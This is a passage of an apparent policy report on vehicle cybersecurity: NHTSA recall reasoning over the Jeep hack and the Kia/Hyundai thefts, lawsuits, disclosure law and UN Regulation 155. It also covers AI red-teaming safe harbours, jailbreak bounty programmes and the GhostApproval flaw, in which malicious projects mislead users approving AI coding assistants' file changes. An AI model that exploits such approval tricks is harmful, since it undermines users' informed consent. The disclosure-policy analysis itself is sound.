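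| Factor | Range in NHTSA's proposal | The Jeep flaw on 21 July 2015 | Favours a recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since discovery | Less than a day to more than six months | 18 months since an outside firm's test for FCA US | Probably |
| Expertise needed | Layman to expert | Two professional security researchers, working for months | No |
| Accessibility of knowledge about the system | Public to restricted | Mostly restricted, with a public talk planned for August | Increasingly |
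| Window of opportunity | Unlimited to very narrow | Open while the car was connected to the mobile network | Yes |
| Equipment needed | Standard to highly specialised | A laptop and a mobile phone, according to Greenberg's *Wired* article | Yes |

NHTSA did not explain whether the passage of time counts for or against a recall. Attackers have had longer to find an old flaw, and the maker has had longer to repair it, which favours a recall. But FCA US could have taken the same 18 months as reassurance, since it had seen no use of the flaw "except in a research setting".

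The need for expertise was the company's best argument, but it weakens once experts publish work that others can learn from. The window of opportunity changed even faster. Within two days, Sprint's block had limited the attack to people within about 30 metres of a car, although most of the cars still had the old software. An assessment on 24 July could therefore have reached a different result from one on 21 July. A regulator using these factors would have to decide whether a safeguard outside the car and under someone else's control should count in the maker's favour.

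Two other passages in the proposal would have helped NHTSA. One said the agency may treat a flaw as a defect that compels a recall if, for example, it is in an entry point such as the entertainment system and allows remote access to braking, steering or acceleration. The other said the rarity of attacks matters less when the potential harm is substantial. Together they make a strong case for a Jeep recall on 21 July, but they would give little support for a recall over a flaw like BMW's, which did not reach the brakes or steering. NHTSA and the FBI had made a similar distinction in a public warning in March 2016, acknowledging that not every hack puts safety at risk, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Addresses Hacking and Cybersecurity* (2016) notes.

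### What the final bulletin left out

NHTSA dropped the five factors before they took effect. It received 35 submissions on the proposal, and some commenters asked it to look further at software and cybersecurity. In September the agency issued a final bulletin that covered only automated safety technologies, from automatic braking to self-driving cars, and left cybersecurity to "future interpretations and guidance". But NHTSA (2016) said that cybersecurity remained within its authority and that carmakers still had to meet the Safety Act's requirements on it.

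In the final text, NHTSA keeps the rule about known causes. It also warns that it may treat a safety risk as a defect requiring a recall if the risk results from a maker's failure to provide secure software updates. That could cover some hacking flaws without any special test for them. Neither version of the bulletin has the force of law, and NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity best practices are also voluntary.

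The postponement left a question unanswered. R. A. Whitfield of Quality Control Systems Corporation had asked whether NHTSA can still take enforcement action over a defect after someone has reported it to the government as a "cyber threat indicator" under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. In June, NHTSA's chief counsel replied in *16-002006 Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (Hemmersbaugh, 2016) that the agency would address this in its response to comments. In September, the agency postponed its response to all comments on cybersecurity. If the Act did bar enforcement, a carmaker might avoid a compulsory recall over a flaw by reporting it as a cyber threat indicator.

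### Why NHTSA declined to recall Hyundais and Kias

In 2023 NHTSA faced a case in which a simple attack had already hurt many people. Some Hyundai and Kia models lacked an engine immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key, and a social media trend had shown people how to steal these cars. On 20 April, the attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia asked the agency for a recall. In their letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2023), they blamed the thefts for at least eight deaths and numerous injuries. *Attorney General Ellison calls for national recall of theft-prone Hyundai/Kia vehicles* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023) also linked the thefts to other violent crimes.

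The attorneys general made both arguments that can support a recall. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *Maryland Joins Coalition of 18 States and Issues Letter to NHTSA*, they argued that the cars broke a federal rule requiring the starting system to prevent the engine from running once the key is out. They also argued that the ease of theft created an unreasonable safety risk, and that the companies' voluntary, phased service campaign did not adequately address it.

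In June, NHTSA refused to order a recall of theft-prone Kias and Hyundais. Top Class Actions (2023) reported that the agency found neither a safety defect nor a breach of a standard, because federal rules do not require immobilisers and the agency does not consider the actions of criminals who hotwire cars. NOLN's *NHTSA Won't Recall Theft-Prone Kias and Hyundais* (2023) attributes the reason about immobilisers to Cem Hatipoglu, NHTSA's acting associate director for enforcement.

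The first reason applies only to the claim that the cars broke a standard. NHTSA itself said in 2016 that a car can comply with every standard and still have a defect. The refusal to find a defect therefore depends on the second reason, which is hard to reconcile with the April 2016 proposal, which based the risk entirely on foreseeable crime. The thefts would have scored at least as high as the Jeep flaw on almost all of the proposal's factors. Thieves needed little skill and only simple tools, could find instructions online, and could target any parked car of the right model. There were also confirmed incidents, which the Jeep case lacked.

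Distinguishing crimes that make the car itself dangerous from crimes that don't could reconcile the two positions. Someone who hacks a Jeep can make its brakes fail while the owner is driving. A stolen Kia still brakes and steers as designed, and the danger to other people comes from how the thief drives. Defect law already separates vehicle failures from driver failures, but the reported reasons do not draw this distinction. If NHTSA disregarded every criminal act, it could hardly order a recall over malicious hacking, yet in 2016 it said it could.

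### What courts told owners who sued

Owners who have sued over the risk of hacking have had to show standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it.

In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Northern District of California, 2015), owners from three states sued Toyota, Ford and GM because their cars' internal networks could not verify who had sent a command. They did not claim that anyone had hacked their own cars, or any car outside a controlled test. They argued that a hacked car can kill, so their risk deserved more weight than the risk of burglary in an earlier case about hackable hotel locks. Judge William Orrick answered that the severity of a harm does not make it more likely, and he dismissed the case.

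The owners also argued that they had paid too much for insecure cars. Orrick wanted evidence of a loss, such as falling resale values, and they offered none. Since all cars made after 2008 had to use some form of the same network, he could not see how the flaw would lower the price of these cars in particular. He accepted that a "credible threat of harm" could be enough in another case. On appeal, the owners' main brief relied only on the overpayment claim. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), a decision that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal and called the alleged risks and defects "speculative".

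The owners in *Flynn v. FCA US* seemed to have a stronger case, because researchers had hacked one of the affected models and the company had recalled them all. The first judge, Michael Reagan, let the case proceed. According to the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit*, he reasoned that the owners could have standing if they later proved that the recall had left some vulnerabilities in place and that these reduced the value of their vehicles. He certified classes of buyers and lessees in Illinois, Michigan and Missouri.

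After Reagan retired, Judge Staci Yandle of the Southern District of Illinois dismissed *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (2020). The owners conceded that there had been one hack among 1.2 million vehicles, by two highly trained researchers in a controlled setting. Their own expert accepted that a vulnerability does not by itself make a product defective. Yandle found it "unclear" whether the system was defective at all, and contrasted it with the airbags in an earlier case, which had gone off without a crash and were undoubtedly defective. FCA US insisted in 2015 that its recall involved no defect, which may have helped it, since admitting a defect would have made that contrast harder to draw.

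The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022 on a narrower ground. By that stage the owners needed evidence that they had overpaid, but they relied on allegations and legal argument, according to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022) reports that they pointed to parts of their expert reports on appeal, but the judges ruled that this came "far too late". The decision therefore leaves open whether owners with timely evidence of lower prices could sue. The judges also credited the company because it "immediately issued a recall" after the *Wired* article, although it had known of the flaw for 18 months.

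### Why a regulator can act sooner than a court

A plaintiff has to show harm to themselves, whereas NHTSA can add up the risk across every car of a model. In *Carburetors*, GM forecast that at most three people would be hurt among all the remaining owners, so hardly any single owner could have shown that an injury was imminent. The D.C. Circuit still found the risk unreasonable, because some of the cars were certain to catch fire.

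The remedies also differ. Damages compensate for a loss, so a court must first find that one occurred, while a recall is meant to prevent it. The D.C. Circuit relied on this difference in *Wheels* when it refused to adopt the definition of a defect that GM wanted to borrow from damages cases. The court reasoned that Congress had designed the Safety Act as a preventive measure to supplement the existing law of negligence and product liability.

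This leaves owners dependent on the regulator's willingness to act. The owners in *Cahen* had asked the court not only for money but also to make the carmakers set up a recall programme with free repairs. Because they lacked standing, Judge Orrick never decided whether the cars needed repairs.

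## How did rules for reporting flaws develop?

NHTSA asked for the Jeep recall a day after it received a report from two researchers who had spent months hacking a car, uninvited by its maker. Researchers who did such work could be taken to court. In 2013, Volkswagen obtained a court order against researchers who had reported a flaw and then waited months to publish it. By 2016, several carmakers were inviting outsiders to report flaws, and some paid for the reports. AI developers have since adopted much of this system, but the legal protections that car researchers won do not clearly cover everyone who tests an AI model.

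### Volkswagen's injunction

In 2012 Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege, then at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands, found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, a cipher used in car immobilisers. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), Thales created the cipher in the 1990s and licensed it to the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic, which put it on a chip. Delphi Automotive built the chip into immobilisers and sold them to Volkswagen and many other carmakers. Volkswagen said it had installed them in millions of cars, particularly in luxury brands such as Porsche and Bentley.

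The researchers told the chipmaker, EM, about the flaw in November 2012 and planned to present their paper the following August at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference. That gave EM nine months, when six was usual for hardware. But EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only on 23 May 2013. Garcia had by then moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue in England, where it argued that publication would help thieves steal millions of its cars.

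York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* recounts that Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial, on 25 June. He acknowledged "the high value of academic free speech" but gave more weight to the security of the cars. The order stopped the authors, their institutions and anyone who helped them from publishing key sections of the paper. *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (Satter, 2013) reported that Birmingham said it would "defer publication" and was disappointed that the judge had not upheld its defence of academic freedom and public interest. Verdult still spoke at the conference but could not discuss the flaw.

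Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote that the judge had misunderstood both cryptography and the role of disclosure in security research. Cryptographers expect a sound cipher to stay secure even when everyone knows how it works, so a cipher that depends on keeping its design secret is already weak. That is a good argument about how to design future cars, but it offers less to owners of existing cars, whose immobilisers Volkswagen could hardly have replaced by August.

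A Dutch judge had decided a similar case the other way in 2008. Researchers from the same Radboud group had found serious flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip in Dutch public transport cards and London's Oyster card, and its maker, NXP, sued to stop their paper. The judge held that freedom of expression protected publication and that the researchers had acted carefully in telling NXP first. Garcia may therefore have lost the right to publish by moving to Birmingham.

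USENIX finally published the immobiliser paper in 2015. In *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*, King and Henderson (2015) wrote that the paper "remains important and relevant" after two years. SOLV (2015) quotes the researchers as saying that they had kept in open contact with the manufacturer since November 2012 and understood that it had taken measures against some of the attacks.

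### Whose permission does a researcher need?

Fiat Chrysler never took Miller and Valasek to court, but on the day of the Jeep recall it raised the possibility that work like theirs was illegal. The Washington Times (2015) reported the company as saying that the two men's research manipulating its software "constitutes criminal action". The company's own statement applied only to manipulation without authorisation.

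The law did not specify whose authorisation counted. Miller owned the Jeep but not the copyright in its software, so in July 2015 a carmaker had a legal argument even against someone who experimented only on their own car.

### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep such disputes out of court. The researcher first sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the attack. The maker acknowledges it, so the researcher knows that somebody responsible has read it. Engineers then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and which products have it. To do this, the maker may need to alert its customers or suppliers. That step seems to have failed in the Megamos case, because EM had the report for six months before Volkswagen heard about the paper.

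After writing and testing a fix, the maker distributes it and publishes an advisory. The researcher publishes the technical account at the same time or soon after. Many flaws also receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name.

Researchers usually set a date after which they will publish a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The customary wait is six weeks for software and six months for hardware, according to Communications of the ACM. CERT/CC's standard period is 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team generally holds back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Miller and Valasek gave FCA US about nine months.

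A flaw that customers don't know about does little harm to the product's maker, whereas repairing it takes engineers away from other work and may alarm buyers. A maker with no deadline can therefore keep putting off the repair. With a deadline, it knows when customers, journalists and criminals will learn of the flaw and has a strong reason to finish before then. The pressure can also produce a hurried patch that blocks the demonstrated attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

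The maker also has to believe that the researcher is free to publish. If it can get an injunction, or frighten the researcher by suggesting the work was criminal, the deadline no longer pressures it to fix the flaw. Legal protection for researchers therefore also affects how quickly makers repair their products.

### The copyright exemption

The copyright problem came from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Congress wanted to protect copyright owners in the digital market, but cars also contain copyrighted software behind such locks. A researcher who unlocked that software to look for flaws could break the law without selling or sharing any copies.

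Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumventing copyright access controls, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024).

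In October 2015, three months after the Jeep recall, the Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for good-faith security research that covered cars. General Motors and the carmakers' trade association had opposed it. The Librarian delayed the exemption by a year to give other agencies time to prepare, and required researchers to acquire the vehicle lawfully and test it in a controlled setting. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the controlled-setting condition and extended the exemption beyond a fixed list of devices.

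Renewal is now almost routine. In 2023 the Register received 38 renewal petitions, and the following year recommended granting them all. Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research and, separately, vehicle diagnosis and repair. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that in October the Register planned to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition. If the Librarian agrees, the research exemption will last until October 2030, when researchers will have to petition again.

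The exemption removes only the copyright threat. Another US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, so researchers who own a car could still break the law by testing the carmaker's servers. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that Act. Its policy binds federal prosecutors, but a company can still sue.

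### Carmakers start asking for reports

In 2015, carmakers set up the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), through which companies tell each other about threats and vulnerabilities. A carmaker that learns of a flaw in a supplier's part can warn competitors that buy the same part, which would have been useful in the Megamos case. But Auto-ISAC does not oblige members to repair flaws, and it gives outside researchers nowhere to send a report.

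Individual carmakers set up their own programmes for reporting flaws. In 2015, Tesla opened a bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for the flaws they report. GM followed in January 2016 with a reporting programme that at first paid nothing, but GM promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules. In July 2016, a year after its statement about criminal action, FCA US began paying $150 to $1,500 per flaw.

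Under GM's original terms, researchers could publish only after the company confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Anyone who accepted its promise not to sue therefore gave up the ability to set a deadline for publication. This favored GM, which had taken almost five years to fix the OnStar flaw. A bounty can have the same effect if the maker pays on condition of silence.

### Programmes for testing AI models

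In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the risk of a closed account or a lawsuit was discouraging independent safety research. Developers' terms of service forbid much of what a tester must do, such as trying to obtain harmful answers, and automated enforcement may not distinguish a tester from a criminal.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows the developer's disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The second is harder to keep because any criminal can claim to be a researcher. They suggested that developers let independent bodies such as universities vouch for testers, and give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

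A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, dealt with what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It recommended a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce and triage flaws more easily, and disclosure programmes that accept safety failures as well as security bugs. It also called for shared infrastructure to pass reports between companies, because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others. A tester who reports it to only one company may leave the rest exposed, much as the researchers who wrote to EM did not reach Volkswagen.

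HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026), companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. It does not protect researchers from companies that have not joined.

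The largest developers keep more control. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network through applications, commissions the work itself and may ask some members for as little as five to ten hours a year. It runs a separate access programme for research on subjects such as safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson describes it, covers testing whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. The policy restricts disclosure without notice from the company, though Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Researchers' freedom to publish under this policy depends on how long Anthropic can ask them to wait.

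In 2026 Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks that get past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. A traditional bug programme might reject these, since a jailbreak need not involve an error in the company's code. But the programme covers only one model and one kind of harm, so a tester who found that the same model gave dangerous medical advice would have to report it through another channel.

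### Where the law still leaves AI testers exposed

The Justice Department wrote its 2022 policy for security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and HackerOne has asked the department for guidance. A researcher who extracts another customer's data from a chatbot has found an ordinary security flaw. It is less clear that a prosecutor would count showing that the chatbot treats applicants differently by race as security research, though that flaw may be just as harmful.

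Copyright law has a similar gap. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. On that reasoning, the reform that helped car researchers would do little for people testing hosted models, because developers can close a researcher's account without relying on copyright law.

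The meaning of "authorisation" is also unsettled. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which was on appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, concerns whether an AI agent breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it logs in with a customer's details against Amazon's wishes. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that an agent acting for the account holder should count as authorised, but concedes that precedent does not settle the matter. The answer will affect researchers who use AI agents for testing.

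British researchers are still waiting for a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's hacking law. The researchers' group disclose.io reported in its bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) that reform had stalled. Researchers describe the proposed defence as so narrow that it would exclude bug-bounty work and developing proofs of concept.

### Six makers disagree about GhostApproval

Even a researcher with full legal protection needs the maker to agree that there is something to fix. In early 2026 the security company Wiz sent six makers of AI coding assistants a report on a weakness it called GhostApproval. These assistants ask the user's permission before changing certain files, and Wiz found that a malicious project could mislead users about what they were approving. Wiz published the finding on 7 July. The table combines the makers' responses listed in *Policy Pulse* and in Infosecurity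 Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

| Maker (product) | Did it accept the finding as a vulnerability? | State of the fix in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer) | Yes | Fixed, with a CVE number |
| Cursor | Yes | Fixed, with a CVE number |
| Google (Antigravity) | Yes | Fixed, with a CVE number pending |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | No | Had added a related warning before the report arrived |
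| Augment | Acknowledged the report | No fix |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report | No fix |

Anthropic argued that users who trust a project folder and approve a change are responsible for that decision, so the scenario was "outside our threat model". A threat model is a maker's list of the attacks it commits to defending against. Because the usual definition of a vulnerability depends on what the maker intended, a maker can dispute almost any report by saying it intended the behaviour.

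Wiz had the stronger argument on consent, because approval means little if the prompt does not show what the user is approving. Anthropic's own conduct supports Wiz's position. Nine days before it received the report, it had released a version of Claude Code with warnings about the kind of file involved, so its users had some protection while the company denied that there was a vulnerability. The classification still matters because a finding that the maker rejects may get no CVE number, advisory or deadline, and makers could easily escape a legal duty to fix "vulnerabilities" if each could decide what counts as one.

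Wiz published while the last two makers' users were still exposed, which is a more familiar problem. *Policy Pulse* describes the two makers' fixes as in progress, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that both makers had stopped responding.

### Does publication protect people or help attackers?

The best evidence that publishing flaws speeds up repairs comes from ordinary software. In a 2010 paper based partly on CERT/CC's records, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The OnStar and Jeep cases also suggest this, but they are weaker evidence because they differed in much besides publicity.

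By November 2026, researchers at Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in AI tools built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. All five flaws that they had identified publicly had fixes, while many of those they had reported only in private did not, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, or the researchers may have waited for fixes before publishing, as careful researchers do.

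Evidence also supports Volkswagen's fear that publication helps criminals. *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at Symantec, examined flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure and reported that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times afterward. The Hyundai and Kia thefts showed a similar effect, as a method spread on social media to people who would never have worked it out themselves. However, no researcher had coordinated that release with the makers, and the cars had no quick fix.

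Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. During that time, attackers who knew of the flaws could keep using them, and their victims had no warning. Publication seems to replace a few skilled attackers with many less skilled ones, and at the same time lets defenders act. Whether this leaves users safer depends mostly on whether they can get a fix quickly.

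Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do. It also notes that attackers can build working attacks from public reports or by studying a patch, so withholding a report does not keep the flaw secret once a fix is out. In Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for "discoverability", while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. A researcher could therefore raise an unfixed jailbreak's severity score by publishing it, even though the jailbreak itself has not changed.

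Ranking confidential reports below public ones is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a developer has to act. If lower-ranked reports wait longer, researchers have a reason to go public, which coordinated disclosure tries to avoid. A deadline that starts when a flaw is privately reported removes that incentive. Such a deadline suits hosted models better than cars, whose owners may take months to install a repair.

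## How did security become a condition for selling cars?

Since July 2024, carmakers have needed a cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation No. 155 for almost every new car they sell in the European Union. The regulation requires them to monitor for attacks after the sale and deal with serious flaws in a "reasonable" time. In 2016, when carmakers were opening their first reporting programmes, both the programmes and the industry's guidance on secure design were voluntary.

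### From a guidebook to a regulation

SAE International, an engineers' association, published that guidance in January 2016 as J3061, a guidebook on considering attacks at each stage of a car's design. By September, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and OICA, the carmakers' international trade body, had told a UN working group about a planned joint standard, according to the 2016 papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. That standard, ISO/SAE 21434, came out in August 2021. It sets out the engineering work that carmakers and suppliers should do and document, but it is not binding by itself.

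Regulation 155 took effect before the related standard, ISO/SAE 21434, was finished. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* dates the regulation's entry into force to January 2021. The groups drafting them had worked in parallel, and carmakers and suppliers gave the UN drafters an overview of the future standard in May 2017. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, writes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) that Regulation 155 can be "closely mapped" to ISO/SAE 21434. The agency pairs Regulation 156, a companion rule on software updates, with ISO 24089. Carmakers can use the standards to prepare for approval, but only a public authority can grant it.

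The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, wrote both regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, a country that applies a UN vehicle regulation must accept approvals that other member countries issue under it, according to the UK Department for Transport. A manufacturer can therefore use one approval to sell in many countries, and may lose access to those markets if it loses the approval.

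### What shaped the rules

In November 2015, less than four months after the Jeep recall, a WP.29 group on automated driving discussed security papers from Germany, Japan and the Dutch vehicle authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information communication security related to automated driving* (2015) lists the papers. Germany's paper already included draft guidelines. The timing suggests that the Jeep demonstration helped prompt the discussion, but the group was preparing for automated driving anyway, and the German paper also covered data protection.

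WP.29 set up a task force on cybersecurity and over-the-air updates a year later. François Guichard, a UN official who worked with WP.29, explained the need for action in *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System* (2017). He asked his audience to imagine that WannaCry, malware that had locked computers around the world in May 2017, had hit transport, and he used this rather than a hacked car as his main example. He also gave commercial reasons for international rules, including simpler exports and less uncertainty about market access. Over-the-air updates created a separate legal problem, because a carmaker could now change a car's software after an authority had approved it.

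GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists 140 papers from 2017, and only one has "case studies" in its title. That paper came from a Japanese research institute and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Governments and trade associations wrote many of the others, including successive versions of a table of threats. Some of those papers may discuss demonstrated attacks without mentioning them in the title.

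The table is better evidence of the researchers' influence. Nakao's *UNECE WP29/TFCS Regulation standards on threats analysis (cybersecurity) and OTA (software update)* presented an early version that covered wireless links, infected media and devices plugged into the diagnostic port. Researchers had attacked cars by all three routes by 2015. The final version, in Annex 5 of Regulation 155, adds "superfluous internet ports left open", which closely describes the flaw in the Jeep's radio.

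Open ports are a common fault in computers, though, so the match does not prove that the drafters had the Jeep in mind. The annex also covers falsified mileage, software piracy and drivers who disguise their identity from toll systems, none of which came from the demonstrations. The researchers probably supplied some of the examples, while trade, automated driving and over-the-air updates gave governments most of their reasons to regulate.

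Carmakers also helped test the draft, and by June 2019 manufacturers with 70% of global sales were taking part in a trial, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018). The task force's British co-chair told delegates that the draft was not meant to specify technical solutions or prevent every attack. The European Commission's expert wanted clear pass and fail criteria, because countries would have to accept each other's approvals. The final text has no common pass mark, but it requires authorities to tell each other what methods and criteria they use.

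### What a carmaker must prove before selling

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires two things of a carmaker. The first is a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to manage the risk of attack. The company must show an authority that these processes cover development, production and the years after production ends, and that it manages risks from suppliers. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check at any time whether the company still qualifies.

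The second is an approval for each vehicle type. The carmaker must identify the type's critical elements, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and consider every threat in Annex 5, where Trend Micro counts 69 attack methods. For each relevant risk, the carmaker must apply the protective measures listed in the annex, or other suitable measures if those are irrelevant or insufficient. It must also test whether the protections work, and equip the vehicles to detect attacks and preserve the evidence.

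The authority, or a testing body acting for it, then checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. It may run these tests with the manufacturer. The authority must refuse approval if, for example, the manufacturer skipped a listed threat, tested too little or supplied too little information.

This approval process is stricter than American self-certification. But the assessment starts from the manufacturer's account of the risks, and the authority tests only a sample. Approval therefore shows that the manufacturer looked for weaknesses systematically, but not that an independent attacker tried to get in and failed.

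### A flaw found two years after sale

Suppose a customer buys an approved hatchback in January 2026. In January 2028, a researcher tells the manufacturer that the car's mobile connection has an open port that accepts commands from strangers. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for vulnerabilities as well as attacks, including in cars already on the road, so the report falls within the manufacturer's duties. But the regulation does not specifically require a channel for outside reports, and the car's logs would probably not reveal a flaw that nobody had used.

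The maker next uses its own process to rate how serious the flaw is. It must mitigate only vulnerabilities "which require a response", and the rating determines which ones do. The maker could therefore rate a serious flaw as minor, although an authority has audited the process and can question the result.

If the flaw needs a response, the maker's processes must ensure that it mitigates the flaw "within a reasonable timeframe". The Regulation does not define this period or link it to the severity of the flaw. The duty applies to the company's processes and not directly to each repair, so one slow repair would be evidence of a bad process but not automatically a breach. FCA US took 18 months to offer existing Jeep owners an update, and under Regulation 155 an authority would have to decide whether that was too long.

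| Step | Time limit in Regulation 155 |
|---|---|
| Monitor for attacks and vulnerabilities | "Continual" |
| Mitigate a flaw that requires a response | "Reasonable timeframe" |
| Report the results of monitoring to the authority | At least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant" |
| Correct protections that the authority finds ineffective | None |
| Renew the management-system certificate | At most three years after issue |
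| Tell owners about the flaw | No such duty |

The most precise deadlines in the text are for the authorities' paperwork. For example, an authority has 14 days to share a new approval with its counterparts abroad.

If the company repairs the hatchback with a software update, it must notify the authority of any change that affects the car's cybersecurity performance or the approval documents. Under Regulation 156, it must also have an audited process for updates and ensure that a failed installation does not leave the car unsafe. It must tell the user what an over-the-air update is for, which may be how owners first learn of the flaw.

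The maker's next annual report must cover the results of its monitoring and confirm that its protections still work. If the researcher's message came just after the last report, the authority might not hear about the flaw for almost a year. The authority can then order the maker to correct ineffective protections. If the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the management-system certificate, and the company may lose its approvals for every model that depends on that certificate.

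That penalty is severe, perhaps too severe for one flaw, and it would stop future sales without repairing the customer's hatchback. To get the hatchback repaired, an EU authority would turn to the recall duty in general vehicle law, which covers cars that do not conform. The maker would struggle to argue that this hatchback had complied, since Annex 5 required it to consider open ports. It would have a better argument if the researcher had invented a new kind of attack.

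Cars are also exempt from the tighter reporting deadlines in the Cyber Resilience Act. IGARR's *Adoption of cybersecurity rules for L-category vehicles* (2025) says EU lawmakers left vehicles out of the Act because Regulation 155 already covered them, and it calls the protection "comparable". But Regulation 155 is weaker on reporting, because it has no equivalent of the Act's 24-hour warning and gives carmakers no fixed deadline shorter than a year.

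### When the rules apply

The table gives the dates for Regulation 155. The EU dates come from the Vehicle Certification Agency and, for motorcycles, from IGARR. The British dates come from the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025).

| Vehicles | New types | Existing types or all new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU: cars, vans, lorries and buses | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| EU: small production runs of cars and vans | 6 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
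| EU: motorcycles and similar vehicles | 11 December 2027 | 11 June 2029 |
| Great Britain: vehicles from a single manufacturer | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |
| Great Britain: vehicles that a second manufacturer completes | No separate date | 1 June 2028 |

Britain had planned to start applying the rules in February 2026. Most manufacturers and trade associations that responded to its consultation supported the rules but called the date too ambitious for companies seeking their first approval, and the government delayed the start by four months. The law entered into force on 13 November 2025, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) confirms the June 2026 start. Britain exempts cars built in small numbers because respondents considered the risk minimal and the cost per car high.

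Regulation 156 applies later to some vehicles. In both the EU and Great Britain, vehicles that a second manufacturer completes, such as vans converted by a specialist firm, have until 7 July 2029 to comply.

### Who is responsible after production ends?

The drafters never settled how long a carmaker must protect a car. Guichard illustrated the problem in 2017 by comparing a smartphone and a car, both bought in 2012. The phone had received about 30 updates before losing all support in 2016. The car had received one update and was still under guarantee, but its electronics were meant to last about 15 years.

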